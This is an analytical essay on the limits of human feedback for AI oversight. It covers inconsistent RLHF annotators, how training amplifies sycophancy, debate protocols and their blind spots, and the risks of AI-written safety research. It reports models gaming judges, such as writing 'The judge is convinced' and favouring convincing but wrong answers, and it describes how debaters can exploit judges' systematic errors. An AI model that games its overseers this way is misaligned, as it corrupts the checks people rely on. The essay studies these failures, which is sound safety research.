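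The prices people put on things can be even less settled. In 2003, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked people whether they would buy various goods for a price equal to the last two digits of their Social Security number, then asked the most they would pay. People with higher numbers offered more. In a second study, people considered a price of 10 cents, 50 cents or none, then said how much they would want to be paid to listen to an unpleasant sound. They asked for more if the first price was higher, and also if the sound was longer. So they ranked the sounds sensibly even though an arbitrary number influenced the prices.

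Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated the study with sounds and found a 29% difference in prices, about half the original effect and not statistically distinguishable from zero. But Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, point out that the data were also consistent with an effect larger than the original. Nearly half the prices were 10 cents or less, which left little room for a low anchor to reduce them. Simonsohn has repeated the Social Security study with his own students every year, and another group replicated it with real purchases. However, Collins, in *Replicating anchoring effects*, quotes a study by Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis that found very weak effects for common goods. An arbitrary number can evidently affect some prices, but it's unclear how much this applies to things people buy regularly.

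### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues apply this research to RLHF. They distinguish four kinds of answer and recommend a different treatment for each. Each of their examples consists of two or three scores that one person gave to the same chatbot reply.

| Kind of answer | What the person was rating | Scores | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: she has no preference | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
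| Constructed preference: she forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artifact: she misreads the reply or the task | A reply that only repeats the question | 47, 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference, perhaps not fully formed | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 | Train on it and preserve differences between people |

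Four proposed tests for settled preferences are to repeat a question later, reword it, change the order of the options, and compare answers to related questions. None of these would catch an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" when the developer meant "informative."

They suggest that developers start by repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 project.

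### Scores for the same reply

The first test used PRISM, a dataset that Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) describe in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. For PRISM, 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to 21 language models and rated the replies with a slider, which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that the raters couldn't see.

Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of similar exchanges that the same person had rated, and in 136 of them (20%) the scores were at least 15 points apart. That percentage overstates the inconsistency, because in 70 of the 136 pairs the person had rated different replies to the same message, which may deserve different scores. Only 44 pairs had the same message, reply and model.

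The researchers classified 25 of these 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine preference. They judged each case by whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the exchange, so they classified every case involving a greeting or a thank-you as a non-attitude. They looked only at people who had contradicted themselves, so the proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are in general.

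Some of these cases may not test whether people's views last. After the first message in a PRISM conversation, participants rate two replies from the same model side by side. If someone has just thanked the model, the two replies may be identical. A participant who rates them 100 and 50 may think she has to choose between them.

### Scores for the same request

The second test used PluriHarms, in which Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the same 150 requests to an AI from 0 (harmless) to 100 (extremely harmful). Ghafouri and colleagues picked three pairs of requests they considered equivalent. In 17% of cases, a person's scores for the two requests in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

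Large individual differences can still average out. When people scored two versions of a question about finding flaws in software, 22% gave scores more than 30 points apart, but the group averages were 48 and 49. For the reactor question, the averages were 80 and 65. More annotators would give a more reliable score for the software question, but the reactor score would still depend on the wording. Perhaps the wording should matter a little there, since one version explicitly mentions ignoring alarms.

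### Inconsistent annotators and harm

The paper's best-known result is that removing highly inconsistent annotators changes the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests and moves average ratings by 13.2 points. This result uses a different measure of inconsistency. For each annotator, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated

$$\text{inconsistency}=\frac{\text{variance of her ratings within the theme}}{\text{expected variance of as many of her ratings picked at random}}$$

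The ratio is near 0 when she gives similar scores to everything in a theme, and near 1 when her scores vary as much within the theme as across all themes. The researchers take a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

The less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings that were 13.2 points lower on average than the other half's. If these lower ratings are errors, they lean toward permissiveness. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points, half the gap between the two groups.

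Removing inconsistent annotators seems to change about 11% of verdicts, not 18.6%. The researchers simulated panels of five annotators and counted a request as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Panels drawn from the more consistent half of annotators reached a different verdict from panels drawn from everyone on 17 of the 150 requests. Panels from the less consistent half did so on 11 requests. Only the total of 28 comes close to 18.6%.

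A high ratio may also reflect good judgment. Li and colleagues generated their requests in graded versions, from harmless to clearly harmful, and mostly kept those in the middle. Suppose one annotator gives 80 to everything about reactors and 10 to everything about company executives, while another gives 10 to the harmless requests in each theme and 80 to the dangerous ones. The first has a ratio of 0 and the second has a ratio of around 1, although the second is reading more carefully. The second would also look more permissive if the first gives high scores to harmless questions on alarming subjects, which could explain at least part of the link between inconsistency and permissiveness.

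### Weak preferences

Changing one's answer doesn't show that one has no preference. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference for A, and that training on it can be defensible. If a person picks A with probability p each time, independently, she gives the same answer twice with probability

$$p^2+(1-p)^2$$

At 75%, this is only 62.5%, so she would contradict herself more than a third of the time.

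*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test. Ten people compared chatbot replies to their own questions, then repeated the comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same reply again in 74% of the comparisons where they had first called it "much better" and 59% of those where they had called it "slightly better." By the formula, those rates correspond to choosing the preferred reply about 85% and 71% of the time. We would expect this difference if people's preferences vary in strength, but it rests on only 75 comparisons.

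Repetition alone can't easily separate weak preferences from non-attitudes. The 74% would also arise if about half of the answers came from firm preferences and the rest were coin flips. Asking a third time wouldn't help, because under either explanation all three answers would match in about 61% of cases. After eight rounds, the mix of firm preferences and coin flips would give identical answers in 48% of cases, compared with 26% for weak preferences.

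For training, this distinction matters less than whether the answers depend on something irrelevant. Random answers, whether from coin flips or lapses of attention, make a preference look weaker but don't reverse it. But suppose a person always prefers A when a question is worded formally and B when it is worded casually. If three quarters of the questions are formal, she picks A 75% of the time. A developer could reverse her apparent preference by changing the mix of questions.

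Many comparisons raise none of these problems because one answer is clearly better. People's general wishes about AI may also be fairly stable. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues showed participants what they had written two years earlier about how an AI should behave, and 92% said it still reflected their preferences. But seeing their old statements may have anchored them, and endorsing a principle such as honesty is easier than applying it to a particular reply.

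### Removing people with unusual views

Suppose 55 of 100 annotators consider a request harmless and 45 consider it harmful. A developer removes the 40 least consistent annotators, 30 of whom had called it harmless. The majority verdict changes to harmful, by 35 to 25. The developer has removed noise if those 30 had no real opinion, but has overruled the original majority if they sincerely considered the request harmless.

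Li and colleagues treat disagreement as information about people's values. In their data, people with more experience of online abuse tended to give higher harm ratings, and people with more education gave lower ones. Such traits explained only about 2% of the variation on their own, but they also influenced how people responded to particular kinds of harm. Ghafouri and colleagues found that similar traits hardly predicted who was inconsistent. This counts against the worry that filtering for consistency would mainly exclude particular demographic groups, but it could still exclude people who share an unusual opinion.

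A softer approach is to give inconsistent people less weight. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) does this for judgments about what a robot should do, by showing every participant the same 20 scenarios twice and weighting each person by how well their two sets of answers match. This is a more direct test than comparing scores within a theme. But the weighting still gives someone torn between two reasonable options less influence than someone who is confidently wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering or weighting would improve a reward model.

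### Optimistic compared with what?

A person may have preferences even if an AI can't separate them from her errors. But if she has no settled preference, even complete knowledge of her might not reveal one.

Suppose an AI picks bets for Lichtenstein and Slovic's student. An analyst who assumes he chooses as an ideal person would will predict that B serves him best. That prediction is correct if his choices are the right standard, but optimistic if his bids are, because by that standard B is worth 400 points to him and A about 567. We can't say which until we decide which answers count. Asking him to think again would not be enough, because when Lichtenstein asked him afterwards whether he was satisfied with his bids and his choices, he said yes.

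The same is true of harm ratings. The choice of standard determines whether the stricter half of the 100 annotators exaggerates the danger of many requests or the average of all 100 underestimates it. A developer could instead use the judgment people would reach after seeing both versions of a request side by side. The person who scored the reactor requests 100 and 0 would probably then give them the same score, but the comparison wouldn't determine what that score should be. The developer would also have to decide whose judgment counts, and what information and how much time those people should have.

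Until then, calling an ideal annotator an optimistic or pessimistic assumption has no definite meaning for questions like these, though it does have one for questions where every reasonable standard agrees. For example, people gave both versions of a question about the education of Goldman Sachs executives an average harm rating of 6. Hardly anyone would defend a chatbot that only repeats what it was asked, so the PRISM annotator who scored such a reply 91 out of 100 made a mistake by any reasonable standard.

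## Human judges when an AI is trained to win their approval

The PRISM annotator who gave a high score to a reply that only repeated the question probably did little harm by herself, because chatbots rarely give such replies. But if a developer trains a chatbot on her scores, the chatbot will give more of the replies she overrates. Her error rate on ordinary replies is then a poor predictor of her error rate on the trained chatbot's replies.

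Suppose 1% of the answers an AI might give to some question are wrong yet convincing. A reviewer who sees one answer at random has a 1% chance of accepting a wrong one. If the AI instead writes 100 answers and submits the one the reviewer would find most convincing, there is a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) that at least one of the 100 is wrong yet convincing.

She may accept a wrong answer less than 63% of the time, because wrong answers compete with right ones. If half of all the answers are right and equally convincing, the submitted answer is wrong only about 2% of the time. If only 1% are right, half of the convincing answers are wrong. If the wrong answers are more convincing than the right ones, perhaps because they are simpler or more flattering, the submitted answer is again wrong 63% of the time. Selection therefore does the most harm on hard questions, where right answers are rare. A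 second reviewer with the same weakness wouldn't prevent this.

In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that RLHF made language models better at convincing people who had only a few minutes to check each answer, but no better at the tasks themselves.

### How a small bias becomes a sycophantic model

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user's belief even when the belief is false. It often increases when developers train a model on human preferences. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) trace the increase from annotators' choices through the reward model to the trained model.

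Shapira and colleagues consider pairs of answers to a user's false statement, where one answer agrees and the other corrects the mistake. For each pair, they take the logarithm of the odds that annotators prefer the agreeing answer, then average over all pairs. If annotators' choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model scores agreeing answers higher on average exactly when the result is positive.

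A reward model can score agreement lower than correction on average even when annotators prefer agreement in most comparisons. Suppose annotators compare each of ten answers that agree with the user to the same answer that corrects the user. They prefer nine of the agreeing answers 60% of the time and the tenth, which is absurd, only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of the comparisons, but the average log-odds of annotators preferring it is about −0.1, so the reward model scores the correction slightly higher than the average agreeing answer.

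Training then makes high-scoring answers more common. If π₀(y) is the starting model's chance of giving answer y and r(y) is the answer's score, the ideal result of training is

$$\pi_\eta(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{\eta r(y)}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_0(y')\,e^{\eta r(y')}}$$

where η measures how hard the developer optimizes for the score. (Shapira and colleagues call it β, but it has nothing to do with how rational the annotators are.) Let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the false belief and 0 if it doesn't. The change in how often the model agrees is

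$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_0\big(A,\;e^{\eta r}\big)}{E_0\big[e^{\eta r}\big]}$$

where the covariance and the average are over the starting model's answers. Training increases sycophancy whenever this covariance is positive, which means that agreeing answers are overrepresented among those with the highest weights, e^(ηr).

Suppose the starting model agrees with the false belief 20% of the time and every correction scores 0. The table shows how often the trained model agrees in two cases. In the first, annotators prefer each agreeing answer to a correction 60% of the time, so each scores 0.41. In the second, 95% of the agreeing answers score −0.5, but the other 5% are charming enough to score 2.

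| Optimization pressure, η | All agreeing answers score 0.41 | Most score −0.5, a few score 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 19% |
| 3 | 46% | 84% |
| 5 | 65% | over 99% |

In the first case, annotators only mildly prefer agreement, but heavy training still produces a model that agrees most of the time. In the second, agreeing answers score lower than corrections on average, and light training makes the model slightly less sycophantic. Heavier training makes it more sycophantic by favouring the few charming agreeing answers that score highly. A developer who checked only the average scores, or stopped testing after light training, would miss the problem.

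Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for best-of-N, in which the AI writes N answers and returns the one with the highest score. The 63% in the earlier example is the chance that this method returns a wrong but convincing answer when N is 100, if such answers are the top-scoring 1% of those the AI writes.

To find out how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues added false suggestions to factual questions, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure." For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Choosing the highest-scoring of N answers made the model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest, and both effects grew with N.

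So the reward models pushed towards the truth on most of these questions. The experiment also doesn't show how much of the bias came from annotators, because a reward model can make its own mistakes. But if annotators do favor agreement, an analysis that assumes they choose well will count the rise in sycophancy as an improvement. That assumption is optimistic, and the error grows with η.

Annotators might favor agreement because it seems kinder or because they share the user's misconception. If shared misconceptions are an important cause, Shapira and colleagues expect more sycophancy when the person who wrote the message also rates the answers, since that person holds the misconception. The researchers haven't tested this prediction.

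They also derive the smallest change to the training that would stop sycophancy from rising, which is to subtract a penalty from the score of each answer that endorses a false belief. In the first case in the table, the penalty is 0.41. But the developer needs a program to detect these answers, and training may produce some that endorse false beliefs too subtly for the program to detect.

### What debate promises

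Debate should make misleading answers less convincing, because a second AI has a reason to expose them. The original 2018 proposal supports this with an analogy from the theory of computation. If both debaters play optimally, a judge who can only make quick checks can settle any question in a class called PSPACE. This class includes problems thought to be far too hard for her to solve, or even check, by herself.

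Suppose two AIs, Alice and Bob, are debating the total of a million single-digit numbers. Alice states a total, and Bob says it is wrong. Alice must then give a subtotal for each half of the list. If her total is false, at least one subtotal is false too, so Bob picks a half with a false subtotal and Alice splits it again. After 20 splits, they disagree about a single number, and the judge settles the debate by looking it up.

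A judge who is accurate on average can still pick the wrong winner, because Alice can control which number the judge looks up. Suppose the judge reads 999 numbers in 1,000 correctly but always mistakes a smudged 1 for a 7. Alice can announce a total that is 6 too high and claim that one smudged 1 is a 7. Every other number she gives is correct, so Bob can only lead the judge to the smudged one. The judge misreads it and declares Alice the winner.

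Bob must also be able to find the false step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) is part of a line of work on arguments whose flaws are hidden too well for an honest opponent to find. In comments on this kind of protocol, Geoffrey Irving, a co-inventor of AI debate, notes that the debaters need similar abilities. A much stronger model may make arguments that its opponent can't answer.

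### Errors in unknown places

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a way to make debate safe when the judge has blind spots that nobody has found. It treats the human as an oracle that answers questions, possibly differently each time. A large computation would give a safe result if it could ask the human every question it needed. That would require far too many human answers, so the debaters argue about the computation's result and ask the human only a few questions.

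With an ordinary M, a systematic error in H can make the result unsafe. Irving therefore assumes that H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ, without assuming anything about which questions those are. Alice argues that a statement is true, Bob argues that it is false, and Bob gets an extra power:

- Before the debate, Bob chooses a set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of μ.
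- Whenever the debate reaches a question in that set, Bob can replace the human's answer with any answer he likes.

If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that survives any replacement Bob makes to the human's answers. False statements then lose, because Bob can choose exactly the questions the human gets wrong and replace those answers with the right ones.

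However, some true statements also lose. In the example with a million numbers and an ε of 0.1%, Bob can rewrite 1,000 numbers, so Alice can never establish the exact total. Each number can change by at most 9, so Bob can move the total by up to 9,000, and the judge's misreadings could move it by another 9,000. Alice can be sure of winning only if she claims a range that extends at least 18,000 on either side of the true total. The total is probably about 4.5 million, so that range is still quite precise.

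Bob couldn't write down his set for realistic questions, because it would be too large. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate. For each question that comes up, the developer asks Cliff whether Bob may overwrite the answer, then resets Cliff so that he remembers nothing. The developer can test Cliff on a sample of questions from μ to make sure he doesn't say yes too often. But Cliff must have worked out a good strategy before the debate has made any progress, which may be very hard.

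A more serious problem is the choice of μ. It could represent the questions people normally meet, or the questions that trained debaters put to the judge. Irving points out that these may be very different. People may be wrong about only 0.1% of ordinary questions, but debaters could learn to steer them towards strange questions that fall almost entirely within that 0.1%. Being right about ordinary questions is then not enough for safety. Bob's power to overwrite answers doesn't solve this either, because he could overwrite nearly every answer in the debate, and Alice could then prove almost nothing.

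The developer could instead measure ε on the questions that come up in debates, which he can observe. But people might be wrong about far more than 0.1% of those questions, and they might have no experience with similar ones.

Wei Dai objects in a comment on Irving's post that nobody can measure ε, because many of the questions have no known answers to check people's answers against. Even with known answers, a developer would need to see people answer about 3,000 questions in a row correctly to be 95% confident that the error rate was below 0.1%. Dai also doubts that Alice could win on narrow questions. If the question is whether a particular program ever stops running, the answers that bear on that program are a tiny fraction of the answers about all programs, so Bob could overwrite them all.

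Irving replies that a developer can sometimes estimate ε by giving larger teams of experts more time and comparing their answers with the judge's. Otherwise, the developer could raise ε until the AI stops making useful progress, then lower it slightly. Irving admits that this "isn't amazing." It makes ε about as large as it can be while the AI stays useful, but the judge's real errors may require a much larger value.

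### People checking AI answers

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when people check an AI's answers without an opponent arguing against the AI. The researchers recruited 106 freelancers to work through 48 two-option questions on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Participants saw an answer from GPT-4 and could research it online. Half of them also got a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research. The list gave no overall advantage. In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's answers after doing research, even when the answers were wrong.

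In a smaller experiment, 192 people answered questions with help from an older model, GPT-3.5. They were right 69% of the time, but the model alone was right 75%. People who also saw an argument for each option scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's score.

Earlier work by Samuel Bowman and colleagues was more encouraging, because people and a language model did better together than either did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that on factual questions, people were most accurate when they didn't talk to the model. Longer conversations were associated with more mistakes, though harder questions may have caused both. The researchers suspect that many participants answered the questions they knew themselves and deferred to the model on the rest.

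That strategy can look like good oversight. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of a set of two-option questions and has to guess the rest, while the AI is right 75% of the time, whether or not she knows the answer. By herself, she scores 70%. If she defers to the AI whenever she doesn't know, she scores 85%, which is better than either would do alone. But she never catches the AI's mistakes on questions she couldn't have answered herself, so once all the questions are beyond her, she approves whatever the AI tells her.

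### People judging debates

Early experiments found that short debates didn't help people answer hard questions about a text. Later ones had better results when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. More recent studies have tested debate on topics where judges already have opinions.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half skeptics, judge claims about the disease. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers. In others, a single copy advised the judge, arguing for an answer that was wrong about half the time. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with the single adviser stayed roughly the same, going from 61.4% to 60.0%.

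In the combined results from Rahman and colleagues, judges' accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the adviser argued for the right answer and fell from 61% to 37% when it argued for the wrong one. Their average accuracy with the adviser was 60% because the experimenters made the adviser wrong half the time. An AI that had learned when it could get away with a wrong answer would not give wrong answers at random.

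Judges with mainstream views were much less likely to abandon a correct answer in a debate (8.6%) than in a session with an adviser (22.9%). Skeptics became more accurate with both methods, and the difference between the methods was not statistically significant.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study with 507 people and a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. The topics were little-known scientific and technological developments, and the researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about their topic. Judges who read a debate improved from 41.3% to 57.6%, while those who questioned a single adviser fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

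The first group had more room to improve because it started below the 50% expected from guessing. The two groups' final scores differ by only nine points, which could easily be chance with fewer than a hundred people in each. Still, the result is in the same direction as Rahman and colleagues' result.

Combining judges' verdicts helped further. When Carro and colleagues pooled several people's verdicts and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate among themselves added nothing. Debate did not reliably help AI judges, and one small model's accuracy fell from 72% to 48%.

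In both studies, the AIs argued for positions the researchers assigned. Nobody had trained them to win, and they couldn't choose the claims on which people are easiest to fool. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their results therefore concern average cases, not worst cases.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the worst case. In this study, AIs debated who was guilty in four detective stories, and the 369 judges read the debate but not the story. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical trick: it anchored the judge on an early claim, used logical fallacies, added needless jargon or wrote more. This side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect.

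The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Individual tricks moved verdicts by 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none of these effects was statistically significant alone. Only 30% of judges correctly identified which side was using a trick. Those judges chose that side 48% of the time, while the other judges chose it 63% of the time.

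Liu and colleagues tested each of these debates on six AI judges and kept it only if the trick swayed at least one judge and pushed none the other way. This selection probably made the effect larger than it would be for tricks chosen at random, but an AI trained to win would go through far more selection. Only one side used tricks, though, and if both sides did, the effects might partly cancel.

Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. They take this as evidence that speaking order matters. But the truthful side always spoke first in the same two stories and second in the other two, so judges may have done better on the first pair because those stories were easier.

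Optimizing debaters to be more persuasive can also make judges more accurate, as it did in a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and colleagues that Carro and colleagues describe. Those debaters had information that the judges lacked, so an honest debater had something useful to reveal. In the detective stories, both sides worked from the same facts and could only offer different interpretations.

### Training against a judge

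Experiments that train a model to win a judge's approval have mostly used AI judges. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model with no opponent learned to exploit its judge, for example by adding comments such as "The judge is convinced." Adding an opponent reduced the problem but didn't remove it, and the judge's verdicts still became less reliable as training went on. With a weaker judge, letting the first model reply to its opponent restored accuracy almost to the level the stronger judge had reached without the reply.

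AI judges also tend to err by approving too much. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) finds that in 14 of 20 settings, at least 70% of a judge's errors were approvals of wrong answers. Training rewards a model for these errors, but not for a judge's rejections of correct answers. *Can we trust the judge?* proposes analyzing human judges with signal detection theory, which measures separately how well a judge tells right answers from wrong ones and how readily the judge approves answers. If people err as these AI judges do, their readiness to approve is the more important measure.

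### Reviewing AI research

AI companies increasingly use AI to do research, including research on whether the next AI is safe. People who review AI safety research simultaneously face most of the five bottlenecks in human supervision that Voudouris and colleagues list: biased and context-sensitive judgment, disagreement about values, limited attention, difficulty imagining what would have happened otherwise, and limited expertise.

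*Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that alignment research done by AIs could be badly misleading even if no AI is trying to sabotage it. Developers train these AIs partly on human approval, which removes only the errors that reviewers notice.

Suppose that out of 100 AI-written papers, 20 contain an obvious error and 5 others contain a subtle one. Reviewers catch 95% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, so they find 78% of the 25 flawed papers and miss about 5.5. Training then removes 90% of the obvious errors, which leaves 7 flawed papers. Reviewers find only 34% of these and still miss about 4.6. A developer who assumed that reviewers still caught 78% would see them reject two or three papers and conclude that they had missed fewer than one.

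In this example, the training has improved the research and even slightly reduced the number of missed errors, but it risks making the developer much too confident. The paper gives further reasons to expect overconfidence. AI may make mistakes that no human would make, so reviewers don't know to look for them, and it can produce research faster than people can read it carefully.

Even if each paper is sound, people may combine them badly. Suppose ten papers each give evidence that a new model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors were independent, the chance of all ten being wrong would be one in ten billion. But if they all rely on the same theory of how the model works, and that theory has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that they are all wrong is at least 5%. The AIs that write the papers often share the same training, and the people who review them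 may share the same biases, so hidden dependencies like this are likely.

Debate could help by breaking a large judgment into smaller ones, but some of these will still be hard, such as how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. The paper adds that current forms of debate have no good way to combine uncertain answers that depend on each other. It makes its case with argument and examples, without measurements of how often reviewers miss errors in AI safety research.

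Irving suspects that these reviewers lean toward optimism. In one comment, he worries about plans to use debate and similar methods for automated safety research, because "people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work." In most sciences, later experiments would eventually correct such optimism, but a developer who wrongly concludes that a dangerous model is safe may release it before anyone runs those experiments.

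## What economics found about irrational people among strategic ones

When reviewers who want a safety scheme to work make mistakes, developers act on their verdicts and training favors whatever they approve. Economists have studied for decades what happens when some people err and others, often with different aims, respond to the errors. The overall outcome can get better or worse, and which way it goes often depends more on the responses than on the errors.

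### Fixing one flaw out of two

Suppose one factory is the only seller of a chemical. Customers buy 12 − p tons at a price of p per ton. Each ton costs 2 to make and causes 4 in smoke damage to the neighbors. The factory earns the most by making 5 tons and charging 7 per ton. The total benefit, which is the chemical's value to customers minus the production cost and the damage, is then 17.5.

This market has two flaws. A lone seller makes too little in order to keep the price up, and a seller who ignores the smoke makes too much. A government could bring in competitors, tax the smoke, or do both.

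| | No tax | Tax of 4 per ton |
|---|---|---|
| One seller | 17.5 (5 tons) | 13.5 (3 tons) |
| Many competing sellers | 10 (10 tons) | 18 (6 tons) |

Doing both gives the best result, but either repair alone makes things worse than doing nothing, because the two flaws were partly canceling out.

Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved the general result in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956). If the total W depends on two things, x and y, then at the best pair of values (x\*, y\*) a small change in either doesn't change W. But if something holds y away from y\*, a small change in x from x\* usually does change W, so x\* is no longer the best choice. According to *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory*, this means that when there are several flaws, removing one won't necessarily help, and adding another might.

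The same article criticizes the theory as filling imaginary boxes. That criticism is fair if someone cites the theorem as a reason to leave a particular flaw alone, because the theorem shows only that a repair can do harm. Finding out whether it does takes measurements like those in the table. The mathematics also applies outside markets. *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* separates it from its economic interpretation and applies it to abstract principles about how institutions ought to work.

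It also applies to a human working with an AI. The limit on joint payoff holds because the ideal case removes every flaw at once, so that the AI has the human's goals and both play as well as possible. If the AI has other goals and nobody can change them, making the human more rational fixes only one of the two flaws.

### Inertia in health insurance

Benjamin Handel found a real case in which people's mistakes protected them as a group. Insurance markets can suffer from adverse selection, in which the people most likely to need a generous plan are also the most likely to buy it. Their bills raise the plan's premium, which drives healthier people away and raises the premium again.

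In a simple example, a health insurance plan covers 100 healthy people and 100 sick ones. Each healthy person costs the plan $2,000 a year and values the cover at $2,500, while each sick person costs $8,000 and values it at $9,000. If everyone pays the average cost, the premium is $5,000. That is twice what the cover is worth to a healthy person, so she should leave. If all 100 healthy people leave, each gains $2,500, but the premium rises to $8,000 and each sick person loses $3,000. The group is worse off by $500 for every healthy person who made the right choice for herself, because she valued the cover at $500 more than it cost to provide.

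In *Adverse Selection and Inertia in Health Insurance Markets* (Handel, 2013), inertia is the mistake that keeps such a plan from collapsing. Handel studied a large firm that had changed its insurance options. Employees who already had a plan kept it by default, but new employees had to choose. Handel's summary for LSE, *Nudging people with better information may actually hurt health insurance markets* (2014), compares two groups of about 1,500 employees with almost identical demographics. One group joined in the year when premiums for comprehensive insurance rose, and the other had joined the year before. The newer group was much less likely to choose comprehensive insurance, which many in the earlier group still had as their default.

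Handel then fitted a model that separates inertia from health risk and from people's dislike of risk. It implies that employees gave up $2,032 a year on average by failing to switch to the plan that suited them best. In Handel's simulations, a policy that helped them switch raised welfare as long as premiums stayed fixed. When premiums adjusted to the people in each plan, better individual choices made adverse selection much worse. The policy then lowered total welfare, doubling the loss adverse selection was already causing.

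These results come from simulating the policy, not trying it. They could also differ in a market where several insurers compete, since customers who never leave give an insurer little reason to keep prices low. Some of the $2,032 may reflect the real trouble of comparing plans, which would make keeping the same plan less of a mistake than it looks. Still, the study shows why the benefit to one person of correcting an error when no one else does doesn't reliably predict what happens when everyone corrects it.

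### When a few irrational people matter

A mistake that barely affects the person who makes it can have a large effect on everyone else. Akerlof and Yellen used this idea in a 1985 model of recessions, in which some firms are slow to adjust prices and wages when the money supply changes. If the change is small, the delay costs each of these firms almost nothing, but together their delays noticeably change the economy's total output.

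The reason is that a payoff is nearly flat around its highest point. If V is a person's own payoff, W is the total for everyone, and she misses her best choice x\* by a small amount ε, then

$$V(x^*+\varepsilon)-V(x^*)\approx-\tfrac{1}{2}\,|V''(x^*)|\,\varepsilon^2,\qquad W(x^*+\varepsilon)-W(x^*)\approx W'(x^*)\,\varepsilon$$

Halving the error divides her own loss by four but only halves the effect on the total.

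Suppose an annotator's payoff is highest when she spends two minutes on each answer, and falls by the square of any deviation from that. Each minute she reads is worth 3 to the AI's future users. If she spends 1.8 minutes, she loses 0.04 and the users lose 0.6. If she spends 2.2 minutes, she also loses 0.04, but the users gain 0.6. So when a person's interests differ from everyone else's, her mistakes can raise or lower the total payoff, depending on their direction. If her payoff is the total, the slope of the total at her best choice, W′(x\*), is zero, so small mistakes in either direction lower it only slightly.

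*Demand Disturbances and Aggregate Fluctuations* describes a similar effect in a competitive economy. A change in demand affects only prices if every firm is fully rational, but it also changes output if some firms follow the nearly rational policy of hiring more people whenever demand rises.

How much an irrational minority matters depends on how the rational majority responds. In *Rational Expectations and the Limits of Rationality* (1985), John Haltiwanger and Michael Waldman found that irrational people have a disproportionate influence when actions reinforce each other, so that each person wants to do more of something when others do. Rational people have a disproportionate influence when actions offset each other, as when drivers avoid a road because it is crowded.

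A simple model shows the size of the effect. Let a share m of people miss the right action by an amount e. The others know this, and when the average action is off by d, their own best action shifts by b × d. The average error must then satisfy d = me + (1 − m)bd, which gives

$$d=\frac{m}{1-(1-m)\,b}\;e$$

| Share who err | Actions reinforce (b = 0.9) | No interaction (b = 0) | Actions offset (b = −0.9) |
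|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53% of e | 10% of e | 6% of e |
| 50% | 91% of e | 50% of e | 34% of e |

Suppose 10% of annotators copy an AI's score, which is 20 points too high. If everyone else rates independently, the average rises by 2 points. But if the developer pays a bonus for agreeing with the other annotators, careful ones have a reason to raise their scores too. If they give 90% weight to the average rating and 10% to their own judgment, the average rises by more than 10 points. A developer who pays only for errors that nobody else has reported gives careful reviewers the opposite incentive, to concentrate on whatever the careless ones neglect.

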